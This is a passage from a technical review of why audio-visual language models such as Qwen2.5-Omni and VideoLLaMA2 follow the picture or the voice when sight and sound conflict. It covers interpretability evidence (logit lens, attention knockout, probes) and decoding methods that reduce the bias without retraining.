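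These gains fit the idea that each sound token carries more information than a video token. Removing a sound token deletes information that no other token contains, while the information in a video token is often also in others. Sound and video mostly agree in the ordinary clips tested, so the gains don't show that a model with more sound tokens would follow the sound when the two conflict.

### Adding video frames

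Baid and colleagues instead increased the number of video frames a model received when answering the AVHBench questions about sounds that the picture may suggest. Accuracy fell from 76.8% to 74.0%. They report the same 74.0% for VideoLLaMA2 elsewhere, so the model was probably VideoLLaMA2 and the larger number of frames its usual setting.

Answers about the sound were worse when there were more video tokens, as one would expect if a larger channel receives more attention. Dilution predicts the opposite. The drop is small, though, at 2.8 points on about 2,300 questions.

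Another problem with the test is that extra frames add visual information as well as tokens. The model is more likely to notice a dog at the edge of the picture with many frames than with one or two, and so to report barking that isn't on the soundtrack. Repeating a single frame many times would add tokens but no visual information. If accuracy then fell as much as it does with new frames, the number of tokens would probably be the cause.

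Baid and colleagues attribute the preference for the picture to shortcuts learned from training data and to vision encoders that had more data and better supervision than audio encoders, not to token counts. The frame test is compatible with that explanation, since recognizing the objects better would give a model more opportunity to apply a learned association.

### Speech and pictures with similar token counts

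A more recent experiment comes close to holding the number of tokens constant. In *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs*, Park, Li and Qiu (2026) gave Qwen3-Omni the same 40 passages as speech, as an image of a page, and as ordinary text, with the same questions each time. They then measured the attention from the prompt's text to the passage in the model's second layer.

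| Form of the passage | Tokens | Attention share | Attention per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 1,170 | 10.2% | 0.0087% |
| Image of a page | 1,080 | 4.4% | 0.0041% |
| Text | 318 | 25.9% | 0.0806% |

Speech and the page had almost the same number of tokens, yet speech received more than twice as much attention, and did so on all 40 passages. The model answered 32 questions correctly from the speech and 31 from the page, so it could read the page well enough. The text form had the fewest tokens but received the most attention, both in total and per token. The number of tokens alone cannot explain this pattern.

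Two smaller models gave results in the same direction. In the 3B version of Qwen2.5-Omni, speech received 2.1 times as much attention as the page, although it also had more than 1.5 times as many tokens. In Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal, speech received slightly more attention than the page despite having only about 63% as many tokens.

In a separate comparison, Park and colleagues gave Qwen3-Omni either speech or video, with different questions for each. In the second layer, speech drew 16.2% of the prompt's attention and video drew 3.9%, even though the video had more tokens (a median of 1,728, compared with 1,170 for speech). They conclude that token count doesn't explain the gap. This comparison is less controlled than the one with the passages because the tasks differed, but the conclusion is the same.

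These measurements come from an early layer, with only one channel present at a time, so there was no conflict. Early attention is also a poor predictor of which channel wins a conflict. Qwen3-Omni gives speech much more attention than video at the start, but on MMA-Bench's swapped clips it did far worse on questions about the sound than on questions about the picture. But those clips contain everyday sounds, which may draw less attention than speech.

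### One imbalance, two opposite biases

The number of tokens alone can't determine which channel a model follows. Models receive more video tokens than sound tokens whether the question is about a barking dog or an angry speaker, yet most follow the picture for objects and everyday sounds, while several follow the voice for emotions.

Qwen2.5-Omni shows biases toward both video and audio, even though the video has more tokens in both tests. On CMM, it often reported absent sounds that the picture suggested, but on Zhou and colleagues' clips with conflicting emotions, it mostly followed the voice. The encoders are the same in both tests, so differences between models can't explain why the channel with more tokens doesn't always win.

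The size of the imbalance is also a poor guide to the strength of the bias. Emotion-LLaMA's imbalance is nearly twelve times as large as VITA-1.5's, but its accuracy gap between voice and face clips on CA-MER is only 1.5 times as large. This comparison is rough because the models differ in many other ways.

A defender of dilution could reply that redundancy matters, not the raw count. Hundreds of tokens from a close-up of a face may repeat one expression, while a brief view of a church bell is enough to suggest its sound. This is plausible, and it fits the finding that a well-chosen tenth of an image's tokens can replace the full set, but it makes the tokens' content the deciding factor. There are also rival explanations that don't involve counts, such as the spoken words that come with a voice, or habits from training. Selvakumar and colleagues trace the preference for the picture to such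 habits because the models' outputs closely resemble those of the vision-language models they were built from.

The number of tokens could still strengthen or weaken a bias that has another cause. To measure this, researchers would need to duplicate one channel's tokens in a single model, with and without retraining, and record its answers to conflicts about emotions and everyday sounds. If more sound tokens pushed the answers towards the sound in one task and away from it in the other, the direction of the effect would depend on the task.

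## Does the model fail to hear, or hear and ignore?

When a model reports a bell although the soundtrack contains barking, it may have missed the barking, or recognised it and ignored it. A better audio encoder would help in the first case but might do little in the second. Researchers can't fully distinguish these cases from answers and token counts, so they have also examined and altered the vectors inside models. This requires open models, and most of the work is on small ones.

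The results suggest that these models often detect a sound but omit it from their output. The layers where this happens are less clear, and there is little direct evidence about why training produces it.

### Reading sounds from inside the model

In April 2026, Selvakumar and colleagues published the most detailed study of this question, mainly on Qwen2.5-Omni 3B. They used 500 clips from AudioCaps, a collection of YouTube clips with human descriptions of the sounds, and swapped the soundtracks of half of them. To make the swapped sound contradict the video as much as possible, they turned descriptions of the pictures and sounds into vectors, paired each video with a soundtrack whose description was unlike the video's, and kept the 250 least similar pairs. In one pair, a bird sits on a wire while a man talks, water runs and something taps.

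The model described what it saw and heard. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, compared each description with the reference descriptions and scored its accounts of the sound and the picture separately from 0 to 1. These scores agreed well with human ratings of 200 descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.82 for sound and 0.73 for the picture. The average score for sound was 60% on matched clips and 23% on swapped ones.

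The researchers then checked for the missing sounds inside the model with a technique called the logit lens. Normally, a language model converts only the last layer's vector into scores for possible words. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a vector from an earlier layer:

$$\hat{p}^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h^{(\ell)})\right)$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$, Norm rescales it, and the matrix $W_U$ turns it into one score for each entry in the vocabulary. The result shows roughly which word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

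Selvakumar and colleagues applied the lens to the sound tokens and took the top word at each position. Words such as "drill", "horse" and "keyboard", some of them in Chinese, appeared mostly in the last five layers. Words for sources of sound appeared more consistently than words for actions, such as "drilling". The judge then scored how many of the reference sounds these words covered, and the researchers repeated the test on two other models.

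| Model | Reference sounds covered by the decoded words | Sound score of descriptions, swapped clips |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 61.4% | 23% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 75.4% | 22.1% |
| VideoLLaMA 2.1 | 59.9% | 34.1% |

These gaps probably overstate how much the models leave out, because a description loses marks for sounds it invents, while the decoded words are scored only on what they cover. Examples in the judge's instructions suggest this penalty is moderate. A description that correctly reported a car engine but added wind got 0.80, and one that caught a drill, missed music and a man speaking, and invented three other sounds got 0.25.

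The decoded words also have many more chances to match the reference than a description does. At about 25 sound tokens per second, a ten-second clip has 250 positions, each with a top word at every layer. A description mentions only a few sounds. Scoring each clip's decoded words against another clip's reference would show how many matches arise by chance.

Chance matches are unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, and a drill that is out of view can't have come from the picture. The lens may also miss sounds, since it detects only information that a layer already represents in the same form as the output vocabulary. A sound that becomes readable in the last five layers may have been present much earlier in another form.

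### Blocking the view of one channel

Information about a sound can be present inside the model without affecting its answer. To test whether the answer depends on it, Selvakumar and colleagues used attention knockout, which blocks attention between chosen tokens. Setting a token's score to $-\infty$ before the softmax makes its weight zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still sum to one.

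The researchers asked the model to describe only the video or only the sound. They then stopped the words it was writing from drawing on either the sound tokens or the video tokens in a block of nine neighbouring layers, and moved that block through the network. The table gives the approximate size of the largest effects, in relative terms.

| Prompt and clips | Sound blocked | Video blocked |
|---|---|---|
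| See, matched | No clear loss | 10% loss |
| See, swapped | No clear loss | 40% loss |
| Hear, matched | 10% loss | 10% loss |
| Hear, swapped | 50% loss | 50% recovery |

On matched clips, the model's score dropped little when it couldn't use the sound, presumably because it could guess most of the sounds from the picture. On swapped clips, where the picture doesn't help, blocking the sound lowered the score by up to half. Blocking the video instead, in the final layers, improved the descriptions of the sound and recovered about half of the lost performance.

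The size of that recovery is uncertain. The score would reach about 42% if the recovery closed half the gap between 23% and 60%, but only about 35% if it was a 50% rise from 23%. Some of the gain could also come from the model inventing fewer sounds rather than naming more of the right ones. Either way, access to the picture in those layers lowered the score. Blocking it also greatly improved VideoLLaMA 2.1's descriptions of swapped soundtracks. MiniCPM-o 2.6 improved less, and it also described the sound better on matched clips when it couldn't use the video.

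Selvakumar and colleagues conclude that vision actively suppresses the sound. The knockouts show that the picture interferes with the sound, but not necessarily that it suppresses it. If the picture and the sound each raise the scores of the words that match them, and the picture has the larger effect, removing the picture would leave the words that match the sound with the highest scores, even if nothing had weakened the sound.

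*Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), a study of conflicts between speech and text, leaves the same ambiguity. The researchers adapted Billa's ALME questions and tested Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox. They ranked attention heads and other components by how much each mattered for answering from text alone, then did the same for speech. The smallest sets of components that could reproduce most of the model's performance, called circuits, contained 20% of the components in Qwen2-Audio and 10% in Ultravox.

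On conflicts over an adjective, such as "open" against "closed", Qwen2-Audio followed the speech 33% of the time. Disabling the text circuit raised this to 82%, and raised Ultravox's rate from 37% to 92%. Across all four kinds of conflict, the rates with the text circuit disabled were between 67% and 95%. A model with no usable information about the speech would be near 50%, so the text must not have erased the speech. Cho and colleagues describe this, too, as active suppression, but disabling the text circuit would also raise the rates if the text had merely outweighed the speech.

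### Attention weight is a poor guide to influence

Selvakumar and colleagues also measured how much attention the generated words give each channel. The sound tokens received 40% to 50% in layers 0 to 5 and nearly zero after that, while the video's share rose to between 20% and 40% in layers 15 to 30. Blocking the sound nevertheless did increasing damage from the middle layers on, and the most in the final ones, so the attention figures alone don't show whether the model is still using the sound.

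Average attention can hide a connection that matters. Suppose a layer has 16 heads, and only one attends to the sound, giving it full attention at one word in 20. The average share is then 1/320, or about 0.3%, but that head may determine which sound the description names. *OmniDrop* (2026) provides some evidence that attention becomes more selective in later layers. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, the 20% of sound and video tokens that received the most attention got less than 60% of the total in early layers, but their share peaked above 70% from the middle layers on.

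A token's effect also depends on the vector it passes on, which the layer multiplies by the weight. A weight of 0.02 on a vector of length 10 adds as much as a weight of 0.4 on a vector of length 0.5.

High attention can be just as misleading. In *From Senses to Decisions*, Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) studied the same 3B model on multiple-choice questions. Attention to the video jumped at layer 31, five layers from the end, but most of the increase went to a few tokens with unusually long vectors, generally the first token in a frame. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks because they collect attention without passing on much useful information.

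To test whether that attention mattered, Suharitdamrong and colleagues blocked it from layer 31 onwards. When they stopped all text tokens from attending to the video, accuracy on AV-SpeakerBench, a test about people speaking in videos, went from 42.2% to 42.3%. When they also blocked attention to the sound, it was 42.5%. The model evidently didn't need to attend to the video in those layers, at least for these questions.

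### What MMA-Bench's attention analysis adds

Chen and colleagues measured attention on 100 MMA-Bench clips and found that text tokens received 81.3% of it in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and 56.3% in VideoLLaMA2. They connect this with the strong effect of false captions. However, the text tokens include the question, and Suharitdamrong and colleagues found that question tokens take in information from the picture and sound. A large share of attention on text therefore doesn't mean that the model is relying on what the text says, because the model can also get evidence from the clip through the question tokens.

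The more useful part of the analysis compares the same clips under different questions. Chen and colleagues left out the text and measured how attention to video and sound changed when the question switched from the picture to the sound. They express the change as Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{s_p}$$

Here $\mu_1$ is a channel's mean attention when the question is about the picture, $\mu_2$ is its mean attention when the question is about the sound, and $s_p$ is the pooled standard deviation.

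Qwen2.5-Omni-7B attended more to the video when the question was about the video, and more to the sound when it was about the sound. These differences were larger on swapped clips than on matched ones, with peaks near layer 17 for video and layer 22 for sound. They grew after training on swapped clips. So the question does affect which channel the model attends to, even though the model often answers from the other one.

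Chen and colleagues consider the shifts weak and suggest that the model needs stronger ones. That may be right, but $d$ measures a shift relative to the spread of the data, not its absolute size. A rise from 10% to 10.5% gives a $d$ of 2 if the standard deviation is 0.25 points. Attention is also a poor guide to influence, so even a large shift wouldn't show that the answer had come to depend on the right channel.

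### Do the late layers still use the clip?

Suharitdamrong and colleagues disagree with the view that picture and sound come together mainly in the late layers. They blocked attention in windows of seven layers and measured the relative change in the probability of the model's answer:

$$\Delta p = \frac{p_{\text{blocked}} - p_{\text{normal}}}{p_{\text{normal}}}$$

A value of −0.5 means the probability halved. The test included only questions the model had answered correctly, so that a fall in probability would indicate the loss of something useful.

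The results suggest that information moves through the model in stages. In the early and middle layers, video tokens exchange information across frames and, on some tasks, with sound tokens. Video and sound tokens then pass information to the question tokens in the middle layers. In the late layers, the question tokens pass it to the final position, where the model chooses an answer letter. The model drew on both picture and sound for questions about what someone said, but mainly on the picture for questions about what someone did.

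If this is right, the model should no longer need the clip once information from it has reached the question tokens. Suharitdamrong and colleagues deleted all video and sound tokens after layer 26, and everything in the question except the answer options after layer 29. Accuracy changed by less than one point on each of the six tasks they list. They suggest that the late integration Selvakumar and colleagues found in descriptions may reflect attention to sinks.

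Sinks could explain the high attention to video in the late layers, but they don't easily explain why blocking it changed the descriptions so much. The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation, and Suharitdamrong and colleagues also allow for it. The model makes only one decision when it chooses a letter, and it can gather the evidence in the question tokens beforehand. A description takes dozens of words, and the model may need to go back to the clip for each new detail.

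The clips also differed, since none of the multiple-choice questions used a swapped soundtrack. Running both tasks on the same swapped clips would show whether the task or the conflict makes the late layers matter. Until then, it is reasonable to say that late layers matter when models describe swapped clips, but not that they matter in audio-visual models in general.

### When does the preference become readable?

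Probes are another way to study where a model settles on a channel. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the vectors from one layer, in this case to predict which channel the model's answer will follow. If the probe works on new examples, that layer contains information that predicts the choice. However, the model may not use that information, and later layers may still change the choice.

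For each model, Yan and colleagues trained probes on 3,000 conflicts between image, sound and text to predict which channel the model followed. The model followed each channel in an equal number of these cases. In the first 30% of layers, the probes' accuracy was between about 30% and 55%, which they call near chance. Accuracy rose sharply between 40% and 70% of the way through the network, from about 50% to about 90% in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. They conclude that the preference for one channel emerges in the middle and late layers.

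Using Tri-PvP, Piao and colleagues found, by contrast, that most of their probes beat chance within the first two layers. In Gemma 4, accuracy kept rising and peaked in the middle to late layers, but in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B it almost reached its final level within the first few. The probe for following the image peaked at around 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for chance, when the image was a photograph. In Gemma 4, probes for following the sound were much weaker and stayed close to chance when the sound was a natural recording.

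Both teams tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and took the vector at the last position of the prompt, so neither the model nor the position explains the disagreement. Part of it comes from how they describe the numbers. Yan and colleagues' probes had three equally common classes and 300 test items, so random guessing would be right about 33% of the time and rarely more than 39%. An accuracy of 50% or 55% in early layers is clearly better than that. In both studies, then, early layers contained some information that predicted the choice, but only Yan and colleagues saw a large improvement in later layers.

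That early information may reflect the subject of the question rather than a preference for a channel, since Tri-PvP has questions about animals, emotions, environments and music. Suppose a model follows the image on 80% of animal items and 40% of emotion items, with equal numbers of each. A probe that predicts "image" for every animal item and "not image" for every emotion item would be right for 67% of the cases where the model follows the image and 75% of the others. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, would be 71%, without any information about how the model weighs the channels in a particular item.

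Yan and colleagues asked the same question every time, which removes most of this hint, although the answer options still varied. Their task was multiple choice, so the vector at the last position had to contain information about which option to select. In Tri-PvP the model writes a free answer, whose first word may be as uninformative as "The". These differences could make probe accuracy rise late in one test and level off early in the other, even if the model weighs the channels the same way in both.

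The later rise is better evidence than the early signal that the model is settling on a channel, and it occurs in roughly the same layers where the knockouts have an effect. But a probe can't establish where the preference forms. Testing that would require changing the vectors at a given layer and checking whether the model then follows a different channel.

### Conflict heads and late commitment

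Two 2026 workshop papers from ICML, a machine learning conference, go further and claim that VideoLLaMA2 detects a conflict before giving the wrong answer. Sudheer and colleagues replaced the output of one attention head at a time in layers 14 to 27 with its average, then reran the model on 100 conflicting clips. They classed a head as a conflict-resolution head if the model made more errors without it. They found 21 such heads, clustered in layers 15 to 18, and none whose removal reduced errors.

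*Compositional Failure* then used the logit lens to find the layer after which the model's top answer no longer changes. Across 1,281 conflicting clips, this was about layer 25.5, close to the end of the network. The paper interprets this sequence as a sign that the model detects the conflict but fails to act on it when answering. *Prior Dominance in Audio-Visual LLMs* concludes more firmly that the model overwrites what it detected, but it is a companion paper that reports the same 21 heads and the same layer, so it isn't independent confirmation.

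The evidence for this account is weak. A head counted if the error rate changed by one percentage point, or one answer in 100. The correct answer was "no" for 92% of the full set of conflicts, so a head that pushes the model towards "no" could look like one that resolves conflicts. A role in answering "no" might also explain the clustering and why all the effects went in one direction, which random noise might not.

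Late commitment is also hard to interpret without a comparison to matched clips. If the top answer settles at layer 25 on those clips too, conflict does not explain the timing. Sudheer and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation between the heads and the late commitment. They propose weakening the model's default answer in layers 20 to 24 and checking whether the model then relies more on the clip.

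Their training experiments provide better evidence of a default answer. Three versions of the model with different training were tested on questions where half the correct answers were "yes" and half were "no". Counting only responses that kept to the yes/no format, all three scored between 49% and 50.2%. The share of "no" answers rose from 44% in the first version to 65% in the third, but the layer at which the answer settled hardly changed. The training changed which answer the model tended to give without making it better at comparing sound and picture.

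### Where does the preference come from?

The knockouts show that one immediate cause of wrong descriptions is the picture's influence in the later layers. They don't show why training gave the picture so much influence. The influence may carry over from an earlier model, because developers often start with one that already handles images and add sound later.

Selvakumar and colleagues tested this idea by comparing Qwen2.5-Omni with Qwen2.5-VL, which they treat as its vision-only base. They had Qwen2.5-Omni describe what it heard. Then, for each word, they gave the base model the picture, the prompt and the words written so far, and checked how highly it ranked the word Qwen2.5-Omni wrote next. Among the words about sounds, 66.06% were the base model's first choice and about 85.36% were in its top three, although it had no access to the soundtrack.

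For the clip that shows a helicopter and has a crying baby and a child talking on the soundtrack, the words about a helicopter's sound were the base model's first choices. The words "child speaking" were not, as one would expect if they came from the recording. A second pair of models gave a similar result. InternOmni is based on the vision-language model InternVL, and only 10.07% of its words about sounds fell outside InternVL's top three choices.

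The percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. After "the sound of a heli", nearly any language model will write "copter", whatever the video shows, so some of the 85% must reflect predictable wording. The comparison also covers both matched and swapped clips, and on a matched clip the picture is a good guide to the sound. Running a text-only model on the same words, and scoring the swapped clips separately, would show how much the picture contributes.

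Even a strong resemblance wouldn't prove inheritance, because a model trained from scratch on similar data might learn the same habits. Selvakumar and colleagues therefore present the starting model and the image-dominated training data only as possible causes.

#### Training data in which sight and sound agree

Another possible cause of the bias is that sight and sound closely match in ordinary training videos, which lets a model guess one from the other. Chen and colleagues' later training provides some causal evidence. After they trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on swapped clips, its accuracy on MMA-Bench's sound questions about such clips rose from 25% to 80%, so training data can change the bias. But retraining a finished model on the kind of question it will face doesn't show that a lack of such examples caused the bias originally.

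#### One channel learning faster than the other

A related explanation comes from older research on networks that learn from several channels together, where a faster-learning channel can leave another undertrained. Suppose a simple network adds a score from the picture to a score from the sound and turns the total $z_y$ for the correct class into a probability $p_y$. With the usual training loss, $L = -\ln p_y$, the signal that updates both parts is

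$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1.$$

If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, the training signal has a size of 0.5. If the picture alone has already raised the probability to 0.98, the signal is only 0.02, so the part that handles sound learns very little from that clip, even if it would do badly without the picture.

Yan and colleagues cite work by Kwon and colleagues (2025) that uses these training signals, called gradients, to detect when one channel dominates in vision-language models. The same process could easily occur when a developer adds sound to a model that already handles pictures well. For the audio-visual models discussed here, though, this is still an inference from how such training works, because the experiments on their internal states took place after training and did not measure which channel learned faster.

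#### The encoders

The cause could also lie in the encoders. Baid and colleagues' proposed explanation is that vision encoders had better training, while Piao and colleagues' is that many audio encoders learned to transcribe speech. Neither study tests its explanation by replacing an encoder and keeping the rest of the model the same.

The logit lens results suggest that weak audio encoders aren't the only cause, since words for many of the everyday sounds could be decoded from the language model's representations at the sound tokens. The encoders may still contribute. For Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, nearly 40% of the reference sounds were missing from the decoded words, and the encoder may have lost some of them. A faint or imprecise representation of a sound could also be strong enough for the lens to decode the right word but too weak to outweigh a clear picture.

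#### What researchers have changed, and what they have inferred

Researchers have directly changed only two of the proposed causes during training. Han and colleagues varied the number of sound tokens in an emotion model and shifted its bias, and Chen and colleagues changed the training data. Researchers infer the roles of the starting model, the encoders and unequal learning speeds from the models' outputs or from how developers build the models.

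Separating these causes would require training several otherwise identical models. For example, one could start from a vision-language model, another from an audio-language model and a third from a text-only model, with all three then trained on the same clips. If they all ended up favouring the picture, that preference couldn't come mainly from the starting model. Repeating the training with some of the soundtracks swapped from the start would test whether a model has to be trained on conflicting clips while it is learning to combine sound and video, or can learn to handle conflicts just as well afterwards.

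## Can the bias be corrected without retraining?

The bias can be partly corrected. A model often contains usable information about a sound that isn't reflected in its answer, and several methods recover some of this information without changing the model's weights. They work best on yes/no questions about one channel, where a method from October 2026 raised Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy by up to 17 points. Gains are smaller when the sound and video convey conflicting emotions, and when a question doesn't name a channel, weakening one bias can strengthen another.

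### Moving attention from sound to video

Han and colleagues designed a method called attention reallocation for Emotion-LLaMA, a model that tends to follow the voice when face and voice disagree. The method is one of two parts of a system called MoSEAR. The other part is a set of newly trained components, but attention reallocation also works on the original model without them.

Each time the model produces a word, the method adds up how much attention each head gives to sound, $S_A$, and to video, $S_V$. It then sums these over all the heads in a layer and divides to get the layer's ratio of sound to video, $c$. If $c$ is no higher than a threshold of 1, the layer stays as it is. Otherwise, the method finds the heads whose own ratio is higher than $c$, and in each of them it moves this much attention from sound to video:

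$$\Delta = \frac{S_A - c\,S_V}{1 + c}$$

Suppose a layer's ratio of sound to video attention is 1.5, and one of its heads gives 0.30 of its attention to sound and 0.10 to video. That head's ratio is 3, so it qualifies for correction. The method moves (0.30 − 0.15)/2.5 = 0.06 from sound to video, which leaves 0.24 on sound and 0.16 on video, a ratio of 1.5. Each sound token loses 20% of its weight and each video token gains 60%, so the tokens within a channel keep their relative importance. The head still attends more to sound than to video, because the method removes only the excess over the layer's ratio.

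Han and colleagues compared this with PAI, an earlier method that raises the weights on visual tokens in every head and every layer. The table shows the average of accuracy and recall on CA-MER, their test of conflicting emotions.

| Emotion-LLaMA | Face right | Voice right | Face and voice agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 49.56 | 55.78 | 61.52 |
| With PAI | 52.08 | 54.02 | 60.57 |
| With attention reallocation | 52.28 | 56.14 | 62.11 |

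PAI narrowed the gap between face and voice clips from 6.2 points to 1.9, while attention reallocation narrowed it to 3.9. But PAI did so partly by making the model worse on voice clips, so a smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement. Attention reallocation improved results on the face clips without visibly worsening them elsewhere. Its gain of 0.36 on 500 voice clips is too small to count as a benefit.

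The threshold affects whether reallocation lowers the score on voice clips. With MoSEAR's trained components in place, the score was 59.55 without reallocation. It rose to 60.30 with a threshold of 1 but fell to 58.54 when the method could adjust every layer. Han and colleagues compared four thresholds on CA-MER itself, so the best one's score may be slightly inflated.

The method moves attention only from sound to video. A model that reports a siren because the video shows a police car would need the opposite correction. Swapping the channels in the formula is easy, but it requires knowing which channel the model relies on too much for the task at hand.

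### Comparing answers with and without a channel

Contrastive decoding works on the model's next-word scores instead of its attention. The model runs once on the full input and again on a reduced one, for example with the sound masked. A word whose score hardly changes doesn't depend much on the sound. The usual formula exaggerates the difference between the two runs:

$$s = (1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{full}} - \alpha\,s_{\text{reduced}}$$

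Suppose a clip shows a silent dog and the model is asked whether the dog is barking. On the full clip, "yes" scores 2.0 and "no" scores 1.5. With the sound masked, they score 2.2 and 0.5. If $\alpha$ is 1, the new scores are 1.8 for "yes" and 2.5 for "no", so the answer changes. The sound had already raised the score for "no" by 1.0 and lowered the score for "yes" by 0.2, but this wasn't enough to outweigh the picture. Most versions also exclude words that were very unlikely on the full input, because the subtraction could otherwise raise nonsensical words to the top.

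Jung, Jang and Chung (2025), in *AVCD*, extended this idea to video, sound and text. Their method first measures how much attention the last token of the prompt gives to each channel, averaged over layers, and treats the channel with the largest share as dominant. It then masks the most-attended tokens of the other two channels, separately and together. If text is dominant, this gives four sets of scores: $s_{VA}$ with nothing masked, $s_V$ with the sound masked, $s_A$ with the video masked, and $s_0$ with both masked. Jung and colleagues use the same strength for both channels, which simplifies their formula to

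$$s = (2+2\alpha)\,s_{VA} + s_V + s_A - 2\alpha\,s_0.$$

On AVHBench they set $\alpha$ to 2.5, so the four sets of scores get weights of 7, 1, 1 and −5.

This formula treats sight and sound identically. It mainly subtracts what the model would predict based on the question with little help from either. This guards against guesses based on language, but nothing in the formula specifically prevents the picture from overriding the sound. The step that identifies the dominant channel doesn't seem to change this. Assuming that text was always dominant gave the same accuracy on AVHBench, so that step probably identified text as dominant almost every time based on its attention measurements.

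Jung and colleagues report that AVCD raised accuracy on AVHBench from 78.0% to 82.0% for VideoLLaMA2 and from 60.0% to 66.8% for video-SALMONN. All the accuracies they report on this test are consistent with a sample of 205 questions, far fewer than the 5,302 in the full set. If they used a sample of that size, VideoLLaMA2's gain is eight more correct answers.

Later retests are less favourable. Ra and colleagues ran AVCD on the whole of AVHBench with three models, and each model's average accuracy changed by less than one point. On CMM, it fell by 0.4 to 1.8 points. *CAD* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that AVCD lowered VideoLLaMA2's accuracy on AVHBench from 76.6% to 73.6% and OmniVinci's from 73.4% to 69.6%. One other group measured a gain of about two points for VideoLLaMA2, so the effect seems to depend on the set-up. Overall, there is little sign of a large and dependable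 benefit.

The extra runs also take time. AVCD saves some of it by skipping them when the model is confident, meaning that the entropy of its next-word probabilities, $-\sum p \ln p$, is below 0.6. With two possible words, the entropy reaches 0.6 when their probabilities are about 71% and 29%. AVCD therefore doesn't correct a model that is 90% sure of a siren that isn't there.

### Contrasting the sound with everything else

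Piao and colleagues tried a contrast that deliberately favours one channel. They ran Gemma 4 on their Tri-PvP conflicts twice, once with all the inputs and once with only the sound and the question, and combined the scores as

$$s = 1.5\,s_{\text{sound}} - 0.5\,s_{\text{full}}.$$

Piao and colleagues treat the full input as the biased version, so here a high probability on that input counts against a word. To keep the output sensible, they allow only words that are at least a tenth as likely as the top word on the full input.

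The method cut the share of answers that followed the image from 74.9% to 38.8% when the image contained written words and the sound was a spoken statement. The share that committed to neither the image nor the sound rose from 7.2% to 38.6%, as the designers intended. Answers that followed the image fell less when the image was a photograph.

But answers that followed the text became more common in all four conditions, by 2.2 to 13.5 points. Answers that followed the sound remained the least common in every condition, even though the formula amplified the sound's scores. The rule about plausible words may be part of the reason. The model can't name the animal in the recording, however clear the recording is, if that animal has less than a tenth of the top word's probability on the full input. Subtracting the full scores can then make the image's answer less likely without the sound's answer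 replacing it.

On OmniBench, a general test with images, sound and text, accuracy fell only from 38.4% to 37.4%. The unmodified model's score was already low, so this is a weak check on how much the method damages ordinary answers.

### Matching the correction to the question

Methods from 2026 first identify which channel a question needs. *MAD* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) appends the prompt "To answer this question, which modality is needed (audio, video, or both)?" and turns the model's scores for "audio", "video" and "both" into weights that set how strongly each channel counts. If "audio" gets all the weight, the method combines four runs in these proportions: 2 for the full clip, 3.5 for sound alone, 1 for video alone, and −2.5 for the question alone.

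This raised Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on CMM's over-reliance-on-vision items from 64.5% to 76.8%, compared with 66.3% for AVCD. Choosing the right channel accounts for only part of the gain. With VideoLLaMA2, overall accuracy on CMM was 73.5% without correction, 79.4% with all three weights equal, and 81.3% with weights suited to the question. With equal weights, the formula is the same as AVCD's at a strength of about 0.83, yet AVCD scored only 75.8%. Accuracy may therefore depend as much on how a method removes a channel and how strongly it applies the contrast as on which channel it favours.

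The method by Ra and colleagues, called RED, asks the model to classify the question before it sees the clip. For a question about sound, RED then adds to each word's usual score the difference that the sound alone makes:

$$s(w) = \ln p_{VA}(w) + \ln p_A(w) - \ln p_Q(w)$$

Here $p_{VA}$, $p_A$ and $p_Q$ are the word's probabilities given the full clip, the sound alone and the question alone. If the full clip favours "yes" by two to one, the question alone is neutral, and the sound alone favours "no" by four to one, RED multiplies the odds, making "no" the favourite by two to one. The full method also adjusts the scores by their averages over 100 sample questions, which need no labels.

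The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B from Ra and colleagues, who tested every method under the same conditions. Times are relative to the unmodified model.

| Method | CMM: over-reliance on vision | CMM: over-reliance on sound | AVHBench: questions about sound | AVHBench: questions about the picture | Time to first word, AVHBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 69.5% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 80.3% | 1.0 |
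| AVCD | 69.5% | 72.8% | 76.4% | 79.3% | 2.1 |
| MAD | 77.0% | 83.2% | 78.8% | 84.3% | 2.8 |
| RED | 86.0% | 88.8% | 85.5% | 84.0% | 1.4 |

Across the tests, RED raised the share of correct "yes" answers from 78.8% to 84.7% and lowered the share of wrong "yes" answers from 23.6% to 19.3%, so a stronger tendency to answer "no" can't explain its gains.

A much simpler method does almost as well as RED on these tests. Ra and colleagues gave the model only the channel the question needed, or both if it needed both. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B then scored 81.7% on AVHBench and 88.3% on CMM, compared with 81.9% and 89.2% for RED. A fixed rule that picked the channel from cues in the question's wording also matched RED's selection. This isn't surprising, because the wording of questions such as "Is the dog making sound in the audio?" identifies the channel. RED's advantage was clearer on MUSIC-AVQA-Hard, a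 set of difficult questions about musical performances, where it scored 40.5%, compared with 37.0% for removing a channel.

Removing or discounting a channel can also lose answers that the model gets right only when it has both. Deng and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's answers to CMM questions from sound alone, video alone, and both together. Of the questions it got right from each channel alone, it got 4.5% wrong with both. Of the questions it got wrong from each channel alone, it got 8.7% right with both. A joint answer that differs from the separate ones is therefore not always a mistake.

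CAD builds on MAD but intervenes further only when there is evidence against the joint answer. It scores each single-channel answer by multiplying the channel's relevance to the question by the gap between its top two answers. For example, a sound with a relevance of 0.9 and a gap of 0.8 scores 0.72, and a video with a relevance of 0.2 and a gap of 0.9 scores 0.18. If the joint answer agrees with the video, the evidence against it is the difference, 0.54, and if it agrees with the sound, the evidence is zero. CAD multiplies this number by a measure of how far the predictions diverge, and the result determines how much weight it shifts from the joint run to the single-channel runs.

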